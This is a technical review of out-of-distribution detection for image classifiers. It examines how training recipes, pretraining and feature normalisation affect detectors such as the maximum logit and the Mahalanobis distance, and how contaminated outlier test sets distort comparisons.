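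The proof also assumes that the largest logit belongs to the true class. Suppose the classifier mistakes a beagle for a basset hound. The largest logit is then the one for "basset hound", and smoothing raises that class's target from 0 to β/C. The extra term in the logit's gradient is −β/C, or −0.0001 in the example, so smoothing very slightly *raises* the largest logit. The proposition therefore fails for misclassified images, although the effect on them is about a thousand times smaller than on correctly classified ones.

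This difference is central to another problem with label smoothing. Selective classification means rejecting images that the classifier is likely to mislabel, rather than images of unknown classes. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It*, found that smoothing makes classifiers worse at this across a range of tasks and architectures. They derive the extra term for both correct and incorrect predictions. If the top label has a probability q of being right, the average of the two cases is

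q β(1 − 1/C) − (1 − q) β/C = β(q − 1/C).

Smoothing thus lowers the largest logit most when the classifier is most likely to be right, so the scores of correct predictions and mistakes move closer together. Xia and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by normalising the logits after training.

They left outliers to future work, and results on detecting mistakes may not carry over to detecting outliers, because different detectors can work best for the two tasks. Still, the same reasoning suggests why smoothing might bring the largest logits of outliers closer to those of ID images. An outlier often resembles the training images the classifier is unsure about, and smoothing barely lowers the largest logit for those images.

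### Why an unequal drop hurts detection

If the maximum logit falls by the same percentage for every image, detection does not get worse, because the images keep their order and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order. Xiong and colleagues therefore measured the drop separately for ID images and outliers. Label smoothing and image mixing lowered the maximum logit by a larger percentage for ID images than for outliers. Random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly changed it for either group.

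Their other proposition shows that such a difference lowers AUROC. Let s(ID) and s(OOD) be the maximum logits of an ID image and an outlier before the change, and let r(ID) and r(OOD) be the proportions by which they fall. The ID image still scores at least as high if

s(ID) × (1 − r(ID)) / (1 − r(OOD)) ≥ s(OOD).

The change is equivalent to multiplying every ID score by the fraction on the left and leaving outlier scores unchanged. If ID scores fall by 40% and outlier scores by 25%, the fraction is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. An ID image that scored 18 before the change ranked above an outlier that scored 15. Afterward, the ID image scores 10.8 and the outlier scores 11.25, so the outlier ranks higher.

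FPR95 rises for the same reason. Multiplying all the ID scores by 0.8 also multiplies the threshold by 0.8, so more outliers pass it.

The proposition assumes that the proportion lost is uniform among ID images and uniform among outliers. Xiong and colleagues extend it to varying drops, but only if the smallest drop among ID images exceeds the largest among outliers, which is unlikely in a real test set. The argument explains how a typical difference between the groups increases their overlap, but it can't be used to predict the size of the effect. Neither proposition proves that ID images lose more than outliers, so the evidence for that comes from the measurements.

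### Blended images as stand-ins for outliers

The proof of the first proposition is less convincing for MixUp. It relies on an approximation of the MixUp loss, under which the extra term in the gradient of the largest logit is

Σₖ pₖ (1 + p_max ln(pₖ / p_max)),

where the sum covers all classes except the top one. Xiong and colleagues treat this as never negative. But with two classes at 0.9 and 0.1 it equals about −0.10, which would make the largest logit grow faster. In the two-class case, the claim holds only while the top probability is below about 0.78. The evidence that MixUp lowers the largest logit therefore comes from their measurements rather than from the proof.

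A simpler explanation is that mixed targets discourage large gaps between logits. For a blend of 70% beagle and 30% fire engine, the loss is lowest when the beagle logit exceeds the fire engine logit by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A network trained mostly on blends gets few images for which a very large gap would be right, so it may also produce smaller gaps on ordinary photographs.

Networks also give blends scores somewhat like those of outliers. When Xiong and colleagues ranked images by maximum logit, blends closer to an even mix were harder to distinguish from outliers and easier to distinguish from ID images. Training with MixUp made ID images harder to separate from blends. If outliers score similarly to blends, MixUp will also make outliers harder to separate from ID images.

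### Shorter feature vectors

Softer labels also change the features. Krumpl and colleagues analysed four of their 56 ResNet-50 models in more detail: the original recipe, MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 (torchvision's v2 recipe). The table gives the feature measurements relative to the original recipe. FPR95 is for outliers from iNaturalist.

| | Original | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
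| Accuracy | 76.19% | 77.55% | 78.62% | 80.92% |
| Average length of feature vectors | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Total variance of features | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 2.04 |
| FPR95, maximum logit | 30.62% | 57.70% | 70.93% | 77.52% |
| FPR95, ReAct | 16.75% | 40.46% | 58.51% | 88.55% |

From left to right, accuracy improves and both detectors get worse. The feature vectors become shorter and vary less. With TorchVision 2, the share of activations close to zero is about 100 times that of the original recipe. Vaze and colleagues found that ordinary training makes feature vectors longer for known classes than for unknown ones, which helps detection by maximum logit. Recipes that shorten the vectors may remove part of this difference.

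The features become shorter and vary less, as Krumpl and colleagues imply when they call them increasingly compressed, but they don't occupy fewer dimensions. TorchVision 2 spreads its remaining variance over about twice as many effective dimensions as the original recipe. A lack of dimensions is therefore unlikely to be why the features separate outliers poorly.

ReAct caps the highest activations, which reduces the scores of outliers most when the model is trained with the original recipe. Under that recipe, the features have similar average activations on ID images, while on outliers the averages are lower but more uneven. Krumpl and colleagues found that this pattern gradually changes under MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. The change weakens ReAct, but it still beats the plain maximum logit with MixUp and CutMix, and falls behind only with TorchVision 2.

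Detectors based on distances or relationships among features were more stable. The nearest-neighbour method was probably more stable partly because it scales every feature vector to length 1, so it doesn't use the differences in length that the newer training recipes reduce.

TorchVision 2 is also very poorly calibrated, with an average gap of 41 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with less than 4 for the original recipe. Since its accuracy is 80.92%, its confidence could be at most 19 points too high on average, so it must mostly be too low. This fits the suggestion by Vaze and colleagues that well-calibrated classifiers detect outliers better. But the timm D recipe has a calibration gap of only 3 points, and its mean FPR95 over all detectors is still 15 points worse than the original recipe's.

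### Retraining only the last layer

If the damage is mainly in the logits, it might be enough to retrain the layer that produces them. Xiong and colleagues call this AugDelete. They run the training images through the finished network once, store the feature vectors, and retrain only the last layer on them, with ordinary labels and no augmentation. This takes little compute, and 20% to 30% of the training images are enough for the full benefit.

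On the ResNet-50 v2 model, AugDelete raised average AUROC with the maximum logit from 72.84% to 83.08%, which matches v1's 83.02%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.92% to 80.31%. But the repair was incomplete when measured by FPR95, which fell only to 63.11%, still 10 points above v1. Most of the remaining gap is on far outliers, where FPR95 is 56.2%, compared with 38.2% for v1. On near outliers, the repaired model has a higher AUROC than v1 and an FPR95 only about two points worse.

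AugDelete does not change the features, so it cannot change nearest-neighbour scores. NNGuide, which uses both features and logits, improved to an FPR95 of 58.22%, still much worse than its 44.81% on v1.

The table shows the maximum-logit results for other networks. The comparison includes no v1 model for Swin-T or ViT-B/16, which are transformers.

| Network | Accuracy: v1 / v2 / repaired | FPR95: v1 / v2 / repaired |
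|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 / 72.2 / 70.2% | 55.8 / 68.6 / 63.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 / 81.2 / 80.9% | 54.2 / 83.6 / 60.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5 / 81.6 / 81.5% | 54.6 / 89.7 / 74.3% |
| RegNet | 80.4 / 83.0 / 82.9% | 58.0 / 90.3 / 75.3% |
| Swin-T | – / 81.6 / 81.3% | – / 74.3 / 53.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | – / 81.1 / 81.0% | – / 85.7 / 50.1% |

All four networks that have both versions are worse at detection with the newer recipe. AugDelete lowers FPR95 for every network, most of all for ViT-B/16. But MobileNetV2 with AugDelete is both less accurate and worse at detecting outliers than its v1 version.

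The experiments with single ingredients suggest that some of the harm is in the features as well as the last layer, even though it barely affects nearest-neighbour detection. On ImageNet-200, label smoothing alone had raised FPR95 by 10.9 points, and Xiong and colleagues recovered only about 3 of those by retraining the last layer. With the full v2 recipe, they recovered 17 of 22.5 points.

Retraining the whole ResNet-50 for the same 15 epochs, instead of only its last layer, lowered average FPR95 further, from 63.1% to 58.1%. For Swin-T, however, retraining the whole network gave a higher (worse) average FPR95 than retraining only the last layer, 62.0% compared with 53.4%.

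AugDelete also worked on a ResNet-50 from outside torchvision, trained with timm's A1 recipe. It raised the model's AUROC with the maximum logit from 82.43% to 88.14%, well above torchvision's v1.

### Changing the recipe

Xiong and colleagues also designed a recipe for training from scratch, AugRevise. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and uses blended images differently. Ordinary MixUp replaces the original images with blends. AugRevise trains on both, as an earlier method called RegMixup does, and adds a loss that separates their scores. If E is the energy score, this loss is lowest when

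E(original) − E(blend) = −ln max(m, 1 − m).

The difference is 0 for an unmixed image and 0.69 for an even blend, so the network learns to give lower scores to images that are less like any one class. The last step is to retrain the final layer with AugDelete.

On ImageNet-200, adding RegMixup to the v1 recipe gave an FPR95 of 48.0% with strong mixing and 68.7% with mild mixing. With the separation loss, FPR95 was 42.1% and 43.5%, respectively. RegMixup seems to need blends that are clearly different from ordinary images, whereas the separation loss accounts for the degree of mixing.

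The next table compares complete recipes on ImageNet-200, all trained for 200 epochs and tested with the maximum logit.

| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 87.01% | 87.0% | 46.8% |
| v2 | 88.08% | 82.0% | 69.4% |
| v2 with AugDelete | 88.03% | 86.4% | 52.2% |
| AugRevise | 88.14% | 88.3% | 41.8% |

AugRevise matches the accuracy of v2 and detects outliers better than v1, so accuracy can improve without weakening detection. In a 100-epoch version, putting label smoothing back raised FPR95 from 41.7% to 43.9% and slightly lowered accuracy.

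On the full ImageNet, the evidence is less complete. A ResNet-50 trained with AugRevise for 100 epochs reached 77.70% accuracy and an FPR95 of 49.06%, both better than v1. Its accuracy was more than three points below that of v2, which was trained for 600 epochs. Fine-tuning v2 with AugRevise for ten epochs gave 79.86% accuracy and an FPR95 of about 54%, close to v1's 53%. Xiong and colleagues did not report a 600-epoch run with AugRevise, which would test whether a ResNet-50 can keep all of v2's accuracy and still accept fewer outliers than v1.

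The benefit also depends on the detector. NNGuide was already the best of the four detectors on the v1 model. With it, AugRevise lowered FPR95 on ImageNet only from 44.81% to 43.64%, and did slightly worse than v1 on far outliers.

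## How pretraining and fine-tuning affect detectors that use distances between features

Detectors that use distances between features depend on how the network arranges its features, and pretraining and fine-tuning can change that arrangement while accuracy stays almost the same. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that such a detector will work well, even though label smoothing and image mixing did little harm to the nearest-neighbour detector.

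### Fitting a Mahalanobis detector

The clearest evidence concerns the Mahalanobis distance. Fitting the detector to a trained classifier takes one pass through the training images:

1. Run every training image through the network and store its feature vector f.
2. Average the vectors of each class k to get the class mean μₖ.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix C from all N differences: C = (1/N) Σ (f − μₖ)(f − μₖ)ᵀ.
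4. For a new image, find the smallest distance (f − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μₖ) to any class mean, and reject the image if it is above the threshold.

Suppose the nearest class mean is at (10, 0), and the shared variances are 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. An image at (14, 0) has a distance of 4²/4 = 4. An image at (10, 2) is closer in a straight line, but its distance is 2²/0.25 = 16, because training images rarely vary that much in the second direction.

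The method models each class as a Gaussian and gives all classes the same covariance. Accuracy does not test either assumption. Suppose that, in some direction, half the classes have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 3. The shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An outlier three standard deviations from the centre of a tight class then has a squared distance of 9/5 = 1.8, the same as an ordinary member of a loose class one standard deviation from its centre. If the class centres are far enough apart, the classifier can still label every ID image correctly.

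Accuracy also does not depend on the length of the feature vectors. If the last layer has no bias terms, doubling an image's feature vector doubles all its logits and leaves the predicted label the same. But the class means do not move, so the image's Mahalanobis distance changes.

### A study of 296 vision transformers

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested how much this matters. They collected 296 vision transformers with three kinds of pretraining. Some had trained only on ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, others had first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, and the rest started from CLIP, which teaches a network to match pictures with their captions. All the models were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, meaning they were trained further to adapt them to their final task.

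Each model was tested on NINCO, a hand-checked set of photographs of unfamiliar classes, and on 17 sets of simple synthetic images such as noise. The synthetic images look nothing like ImageNet photographs, so a good detector should reject almost all of them.

Accuracy was an excellent guide to detection performance for one group of models, those trained only on ImageNet-1k and scored with the maximum logit. Kendall's tau between their accuracy and their FPR95 on NINCO was −0.88, where a lower FPR95 means better detection. If there are no ties, the more accurate of two models was also the better detector in 94% of pairs. These models differed mainly in augmentation and regularisation, and Müller and Hein found that settings which raised accuracy also tended to improve detection. The correlation was weaker on the synthetic images.

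The maximum logit also worked well on the synthetic images after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The 54 ViT-B/16 models with this pretraining each accepted at most 2.3% of those images on average, but they accepted between 43% and 62% of the images in NINCO.

The Mahalanobis distance did much better on NINCO, with an FPR95 below 30% for the best models. But many of the same models failed on the synthetic images. Of the thirteen models (out of 54) with an accuracy of at least 84%, five accepted at most 0.5% of the synthetic images with the Mahalanobis distance, and the other eight accepted 36% to 62%. A model with an accuracy of 79.4% accepted none. The NINCO results did not reveal these failures, since all thirteen accurate models had an FPR95 between 29% and 36%.

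### Learning rate and weight decay

Two training settings, weight decay and learning rate, account for much of the difference. Weight decay shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every step, and the learning rate sets the step size. The table shows Müller and Hein's results for the 54 models, averaged by weight decay during pretraining and learning rate during fine-tuning. The last three columns give FPR95.

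| Weight decay | Learning rate | Accuracy | Mahalanobis, NINCO | Mahalanobis, synthetic | Maximum logit, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 83.3% | 33% | 0% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 82.7% | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 83.1% | 36% | 24% | 51% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 83.1% | 38% | 58% | 48% |

The average accuracies differ by less than a point. With the higher weight decay and the lower learning rate, no model accepted more than 1% of the synthetic images. With the higher learning rate, every model accepted at least 27%.

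The effect of the learning rate is especially clear in Müller and Hein's comparisons of models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, the saved state of a network after pretraining. Two such models had the same accuracy, 83.3%, but the one fine-tuned with the lower learning rate accepted none of the synthetic images, while the other accepted 27.5%. For another checkpoint, the higher learning rate raised accuracy from 83.4% to 83.9% but also raised FPR95 on the synthetic images from 0.6% to 39.1%.

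The best training settings also depend on the detector, so tuning them for one detector can make another worse. With the lower weight decay, the higher learning rate improved the maximum logit detector on NINCO by about three points on average, but made the Mahalanobis detector much worse on synthetic images.

Müller and Hein suggest that higher weight decay gives the features a useful structure during pretraining, and that a low learning rate helps preserve it. But when they tested the checkpoints before fine-tuning with the Mahalanobis distance, every checkpoint accepted at least 46% of the synthetic images, including checkpoints that accepted none after fine-tuning. Gentle fine-tuning must therefore have created some of the structure that helps reject these images. Fine-tuning also improved every checkpoint's results on NINCO, so pretraining on ImageNet-21k alone is not enough.

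Accuracy was again informative among models with the higher weight decay and lower learning rate, where tau between pretraining accuracy and FPR95 on NINCO was −0.72. This accuracy is measured on the ImageNet-21k classes before fine-tuning, so it differs from the one engineers usually compare.

Models trained only on ImageNet-1k had similar problems. With the Mahalanobis distance, some of the most accurate ones accepted over 65% of the synthetic images.

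### Why CLIP models did badly

For the models pretrained with CLIP, the Mahalanobis distance performed poorly even on natural images, with an FPR95 commonly above 90%. The maximum logit worked about as well as any other detector and often rejected every synthetic image. Models in this group with quite different accuracies often detected outliers equally well, so accuracy was a poor guide to detection.

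Müller and Hein point out that CLIP compares pictures and captions using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Training therefore doesn't directly push feature vectors to have similar lengths, and fine-tuning may not correct this. A Gaussian model fitted to features whose lengths vary can be badly wrong.

The length of the feature vectors is probably not the whole explanation, because nearest neighbours and a detector based on cosine similarity both discard it, and neither worked reasonably well on these models. Both failed completely on "souped" models, which average the parameters of several fine-tuned networks.

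### What feature lengths do to the Mahalanobis distance

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why the Mahalanobis distance works well for some models and badly for others. Their main example is SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with an accuracy of 87.1% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. With this distance, it had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, compared with 31.3% for a ViT-B/16 with an accuracy of only 84.5%.

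If the features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, their vectors would all have nearly the same length, because the squared length is a sum of many small contributions whose random variations largely cancel. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the average squared length is 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the lengths vary by about 2%. More generally, the squared length stays close to the sum of the variances plus the squared length of the class mean.

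In SwinV2-B, by contrast, feature lengths vary widely within classes, and the average length differs from class to class. The variances of its classes also differ more from the shared covariance. On a measure of this mismatch, SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and the more successful ViT-B/16 scored 0.05.

As a result, the distance partly measures the length of the feature vector. Images with short vectors get small distances, whether they are ID images or outliers. To test this, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of the NINCO outliers by a constant and left the ID vectors unchanged. The detector rejected every outlier when they doubled the vectors' length, and accepted every outlier when they halved it or replaced the vectors with zeros.

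A detector can accept an image whose features are all zero because of how the distance scales. Over the training images, the average squared distance to their own class mean always equals the number of features, here 1,024, so the threshold has to allow squared distances of roughly this size. The detector accepts the point at zero if its squared distance to any one of the 1,000 class means is below the threshold.

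This also explains the failures on synthetic images. A picture of a single colour activates the network only weakly, so its feature vector is short. But NINCO images, which are natural outliers, often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images. Vaze and colleagues had found longer vectors for known classes in their CIFAR-10 experiment, so the direction of the difference is not the same in every model.

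### How far normalisation removes the problem

The remedy in *Mahalanobis++* is to divide every feature vector by its length before fitting the detector,

z = f / ‖f‖,

and to do the same with each new image. The class means and the covariance then come from the scaled vectors. The network itself does not change, so neither does its accuracy.

Normalisation lowered average FPR95 over five outlier sets for 41 of 44 ImageNet models. The table shows FPR95 on NINCO for some of them.

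| Model | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 98.3% | 59.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" | 84.5% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg2" | 85.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 86.2% | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet-21k | 87.1% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, ImageNet-21k | 88.2% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
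| Average of all 44 models | 84.4% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

The models "augreg" and "augreg2" were fine-tuned from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint with different learning rates and augmentation. Augreg2 is slightly more accurate, but with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance it accepts more than twice as many outliers. Normalising the features reduces this gap from 38.5 points to 10.2, so most of it came from the lengths of the features.

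The first of these models got slightly worse with normalisation, as did a larger one trained with the same scheme. Their feature lengths already varied little, and Müller and Hein found no link between length and distance in these models. The other exception was the ordinary ResNet-50, which improved on NINCO but got worse on average over the five outlier sets.

Normalisation also improved detection of the synthetic images. Müller and Hein count a test as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of the test's images. With the ordinary distance, a CLIP-pretrained transformer failed 14 of the 17 tests and SwinV2-B failed 10. With normalisation, both passed all 17. But this CLIP model had additional training on a large part of ImageNet-21k, so the result may not apply to the CLIP models in the 2024 study.

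The ID images that the detector wrongly rejects, 5% of the total, also indicate how evenly the shared covariance fits the classes. If it fit every class equally well, these images would come from almost all classes. Rejecting 2,500 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images at random would affect about 920 of the 1,000 classes. For SwinV2-B, the rejected images came from 634 classes before normalisation and 728 after, so the fit improved, but some classes still account for more than their share of the errors.

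Even with normalisation, one model can accept about twice as many outliers as another of similar accuracy. Among models with accuracies between 84% and 86%, FPR95 on NINCO ranged from 24.2% to 69.8% with the ordinary distance and from 28.9% to 57.2% with normalisation.

Across all 44 models, though, normalisation made accuracy a better guide. Spearman's rho between accuracy and FPR95 on NINCO, calculated from the published figures, went from −0.66 to −0.80. Variation in feature lengths had apparently hidden part of the relationship.

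Pretraining probably accounts for much of that relationship. In the ConvNeXt family of convolutional networks, ConvNeXt V2-L without ImageNet-21k pretraining has an accuracy of 86.1% and an FPR95 of 43.0% with normalisation, while the smaller ConvNeXt-B with that pretraining has 86.3% and 28.8%. Pretraining ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-21k raised its accuracy by less than two points and lowered its FPR95 by almost 22 points.

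Scaling the vectors to length 1 is not enough by itself. The nearest-neighbours method also does this, but its average FPR95 on NINCO was 61.5%, worse than even the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The covariance matrix evidently adds useful information.

### Can a classifier's features reveal unknown classes?

Normalising the features can help only if they contain information that separates outliers from ID images. Li and colleagues argue that training does not push a classifier to learn such information unless it also helps to separate the training classes. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs, which it had not been trained to distinguish from cats. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

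To estimate how common this problem is, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to separate ID images from outliers using the features of an ImageNet model. This "oracle" has an advantage over real detectors because it learns from labelled outliers. It still made errors on difficult outliers, and they call these errors irreducible. Even for the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a very large image collection, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below a perfect score.

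"Irreducible" is too strong for this result. The oracle is a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary through feature space, so a more flexible detector might separate some of the images that the oracle misclassifies. The experiment gives a good estimate of what simple detectors can achieve with these features, but it doesn't prove a limit for all detectors.

In a separate experiment on features that do contain the information needed to detect outliers, Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given set of outliers. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over ten points on average, but the best directions for one set of outliers often made detection worse on another. Without examples of the outliers, a developer cannot know which directions to keep.

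They also measured FPR95 for 14 models using scores computed from the logits. The table gives the results on pictures of textures, with ImageNet as the ID data. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2.

| Model | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 68.1% | 62.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 67.2% | 57.9% |
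| ViT-S/16, DINO | 61.2% | 40.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.6% | 54.4% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 53.1% | 35.1% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 65.7% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2-B | 53.0% | 48.0% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-B/14, DINOv2 | 53.5% | 40.9% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Larger models and broader pretraining improve detection, but the best model here still accepts about a third of the textures as in-distribution. On ImageNet-OOD, a harder set of unfamiliar classes, softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 83.2% for ResNet-18 and 69.6% for ConvNeXt V2-L. Its average FPR95 over all 14 models and three outlier sets was 66.5%.

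These high figures partly reflect the choice of score. For a ConvNeXt V2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, *Mahalanobis++* reports an FPR95 on textures of 47.4% with softmax confidence and 26.5% with the normalised distance. The normalised distance gave an FPR95 of only 1.3% on photographs from iNaturalist. So a classifier's features can contain much more information about outliers than its softmax confidence uses.

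A broader objection to Li and colleagues is that their three-class example leaves out the effect of training on many classes. A network that must separate thousands of varied classes learns many features, some of which will also distinguish classes it has never seen. Their own comparison of 54 ImageNet models supports this objection. AUROC with softmax confidence generally rose with accuracy, almost linearly among the less accurate models. Above about 75% accuracy, the results on ImageNet-OOD varied more, and the pretraining data mattered more.

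Some of that improvement may come from the same overlap that affected the comparison of 525 classifiers. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, on which the best models had pretrained, and AUROC jumped for these models with hardly any change in accuracy. The reply is convincing about average performance, but it doesn't show that a detector will catch an outlier whose distinguishing features the network never had to learn.

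### Models trained on a single kind of image

ImageNet's variety may protect models trained on it from the worst of this problem. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as tissue slides, satellite pictures or photographs of food. They withheld about a third of the classes from each of eight datasets, then tested whether detectors could reject both the withheld classes and images of entirely different kinds.

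In such a dataset, the features that mark an image as a tissue slide are the same for every class, so they don't help predict the label. Keeping them does not lower the cross-entropy loss, and weight decay tends to remove them. The remaining directions are mainly those that separate the classes. The means of n classes can differ in at most n − 1 directions, so with few classes the features may occupy very few dimensions.

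Yang and colleagues measured this with an effective number of dimensions,

r = exp(−Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ),

where qⱼ is the share of the variance in direction j. If five directions share the variance equally, r is 5. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six classes of tissue from the colon, r was only 5.2. On six of the eight datasets, r was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of rubbish, which vary a lot within each class.

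The table shows average error rates with the Mahalanobis distance. Yang and colleagues count outliers as positive, so each rate is the share of ID images wrongly rejected and can't be compared with the FPR95 values above.

| Network | Other kinds of image | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, no fine-tuning | 1.09% | 81.21% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.30% | 68.30% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.55% | 70.12% |
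| ResNet-50, teacher-guided training | 13.94% | 59.07% |

Before fine-tuning, DINOv2 separates tissue slides from other kinds of image almost perfectly, but it can hardly tell a withheld tissue class from a known one. Fine-tuning improves detection of withheld classes but makes detection of other kinds of image much worse. Fine-tuning a general-purpose network to raise its accuracy on one kind of image may therefore cause it to lose its ability to detect other kinds.

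Teacher-guided training is meant to keep both abilities. For each training image, the method takes the features from an unmodified DINOv2, the teacher, and removes the directions that separate the class means. The ResNet-50 is trained to predict the remaining features as well as the label. The developer discards the teacher after training, so the classifier runs as fast as one trained without it.

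This lowered the error rate of the Mahalanobis distance by over 11 points on both kinds of outlier. Average accuracy rose slightly, although it fell by 4.1 points on a dataset of yoga poses. The same training helped much less when the network being trained was itself a DINOv2, reducing errors on other kinds of image only from 22.30% to 21.46%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher so similar to its student can improve it only slightly.

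Their theory predicts that distance detectors fail when ID images and outliers both barely vary outside the class directions. The measurements show a milder problem, with outliers varying more than ID images in those remaining directions in nearly all the tests, even after ordinary training. The Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions in which ID images vary little, which may be why its error rate on other kinds of image was about half that of softmax confidence (25.55% compared with 51.31%).

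## How the choice of test outliers changes the ranking of models

A model can detect one set of outliers well and another poorly. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ImageNet classifiers on 15 outlier sets. DINOv3-7B, a large vision transformer pretrained without labels, accepted the fewest outliers of the eight on photographs of places but the second most on SSB-Hard, a set of classes similar to ImageNet's.

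The choice of outliers can also change the measured relationship between detection and accuracy. If some supposed outliers show objects from the training classes, a more accurate model is more likely to recognise them, which raises its FPR95. This can hide or reverse a real link between accuracy and better detection. If the builders of a test set pick images that fooled one model, models unlike it will tend to score better. When those models are also more accurate, the test can create an apparent link or exaggerate a real one.

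### Outlier sets that contain training classes

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) count an image as an outlier only if it shows no object from any training class, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of eleven outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet. The table gives the share of these images that showed an ImageNet object, leaving out unclear cases.

| Outlier set | Share with an ImageNet object |
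|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Test set of Galil and colleagues | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping labels. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". In other cases the labels don't overlap, but the image still contains an object from an ImageNet class. A photograph of a table knife may include a plate, and the images of stripes in Textures often show zebras.

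One contaminated picture shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with confidence above its detection threshold, so this counted as a false positive. A ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the picture "squirrel monkey", but with low confidence, so this counted as a correct rejection.

A simple average shows how such pictures affect a comparison. Let c be the contaminated share of the test set, F the share of real outliers that a detector accepts, and A the share of contaminated images that it accepts. Then

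measured FPR95 = (1 − c) F + c A.

Suppose 40% of the test images are contaminated, about as many as in SSB-Hard. A weaker model accepts 50% of the real outliers and 60% of the contaminated images, so its measured FPR95 is 54%. A more accurate model accepts 40% of the real outliers and 90% of the contaminated images, so its measured FPR95 is 60% and it ranks lower, even though it is the better detector. A detector that made no mistakes would still score 40%, because it would accept all the contaminated images.

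When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, a vision transformer's FPR95 on Species fell by 25.6 points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. The gap between the two detectors widened, so contamination had made it look smaller than it was. Cleaning can also change which test set looks harder. For EVA02-L, the most accurate of their eight classifiers, Rozumnyi and colleagues report an FPR95 of 40.2% on Species and 33.1% on SSB-Hard. On the cleaned samples, it is 15.1% on Species and 24.0% on SSB-Hard.

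These shares affect how to read earlier studies. In the comparison of 525 classifiers, contamination would mostly have lowered the scores of the more accurate models, so the correlation of 0.65 may understate the link between accuracy and detection. Contamination may also partly explain why Galil and colleagues found accuracy less informative at the hardest difficulty levels, because pictures of ImageNet objects get high confidence and end up there. SSB-Hard was also one of the two near sets in the tests of 56 ResNet-50s. But contamination cannot explain the whole decline that Krumpl and colleagues found at high accuracy, since the decline also appeared on artificial images.

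Whether a contaminated picture counts as in-distribution depends on the task. A program that labels photographs by their main subject would do better to reject the flying fox than to call it an orange.

### A hand-checked replacement

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid these problems:

1. They chose 64 classes that do not fall under any keyword of an ImageNet class. They ruled out the Sumatran orangutan, for example, because ImageNet has a class "orangutan", although the scientific name in its label belongs to the Bornean species.
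2. They looked at every candidate image themselves. To help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely labels beside each image.
3. They removed any image in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible, along with doubtful cases and pictures that did not show the outlier itself, such as animal tracks.

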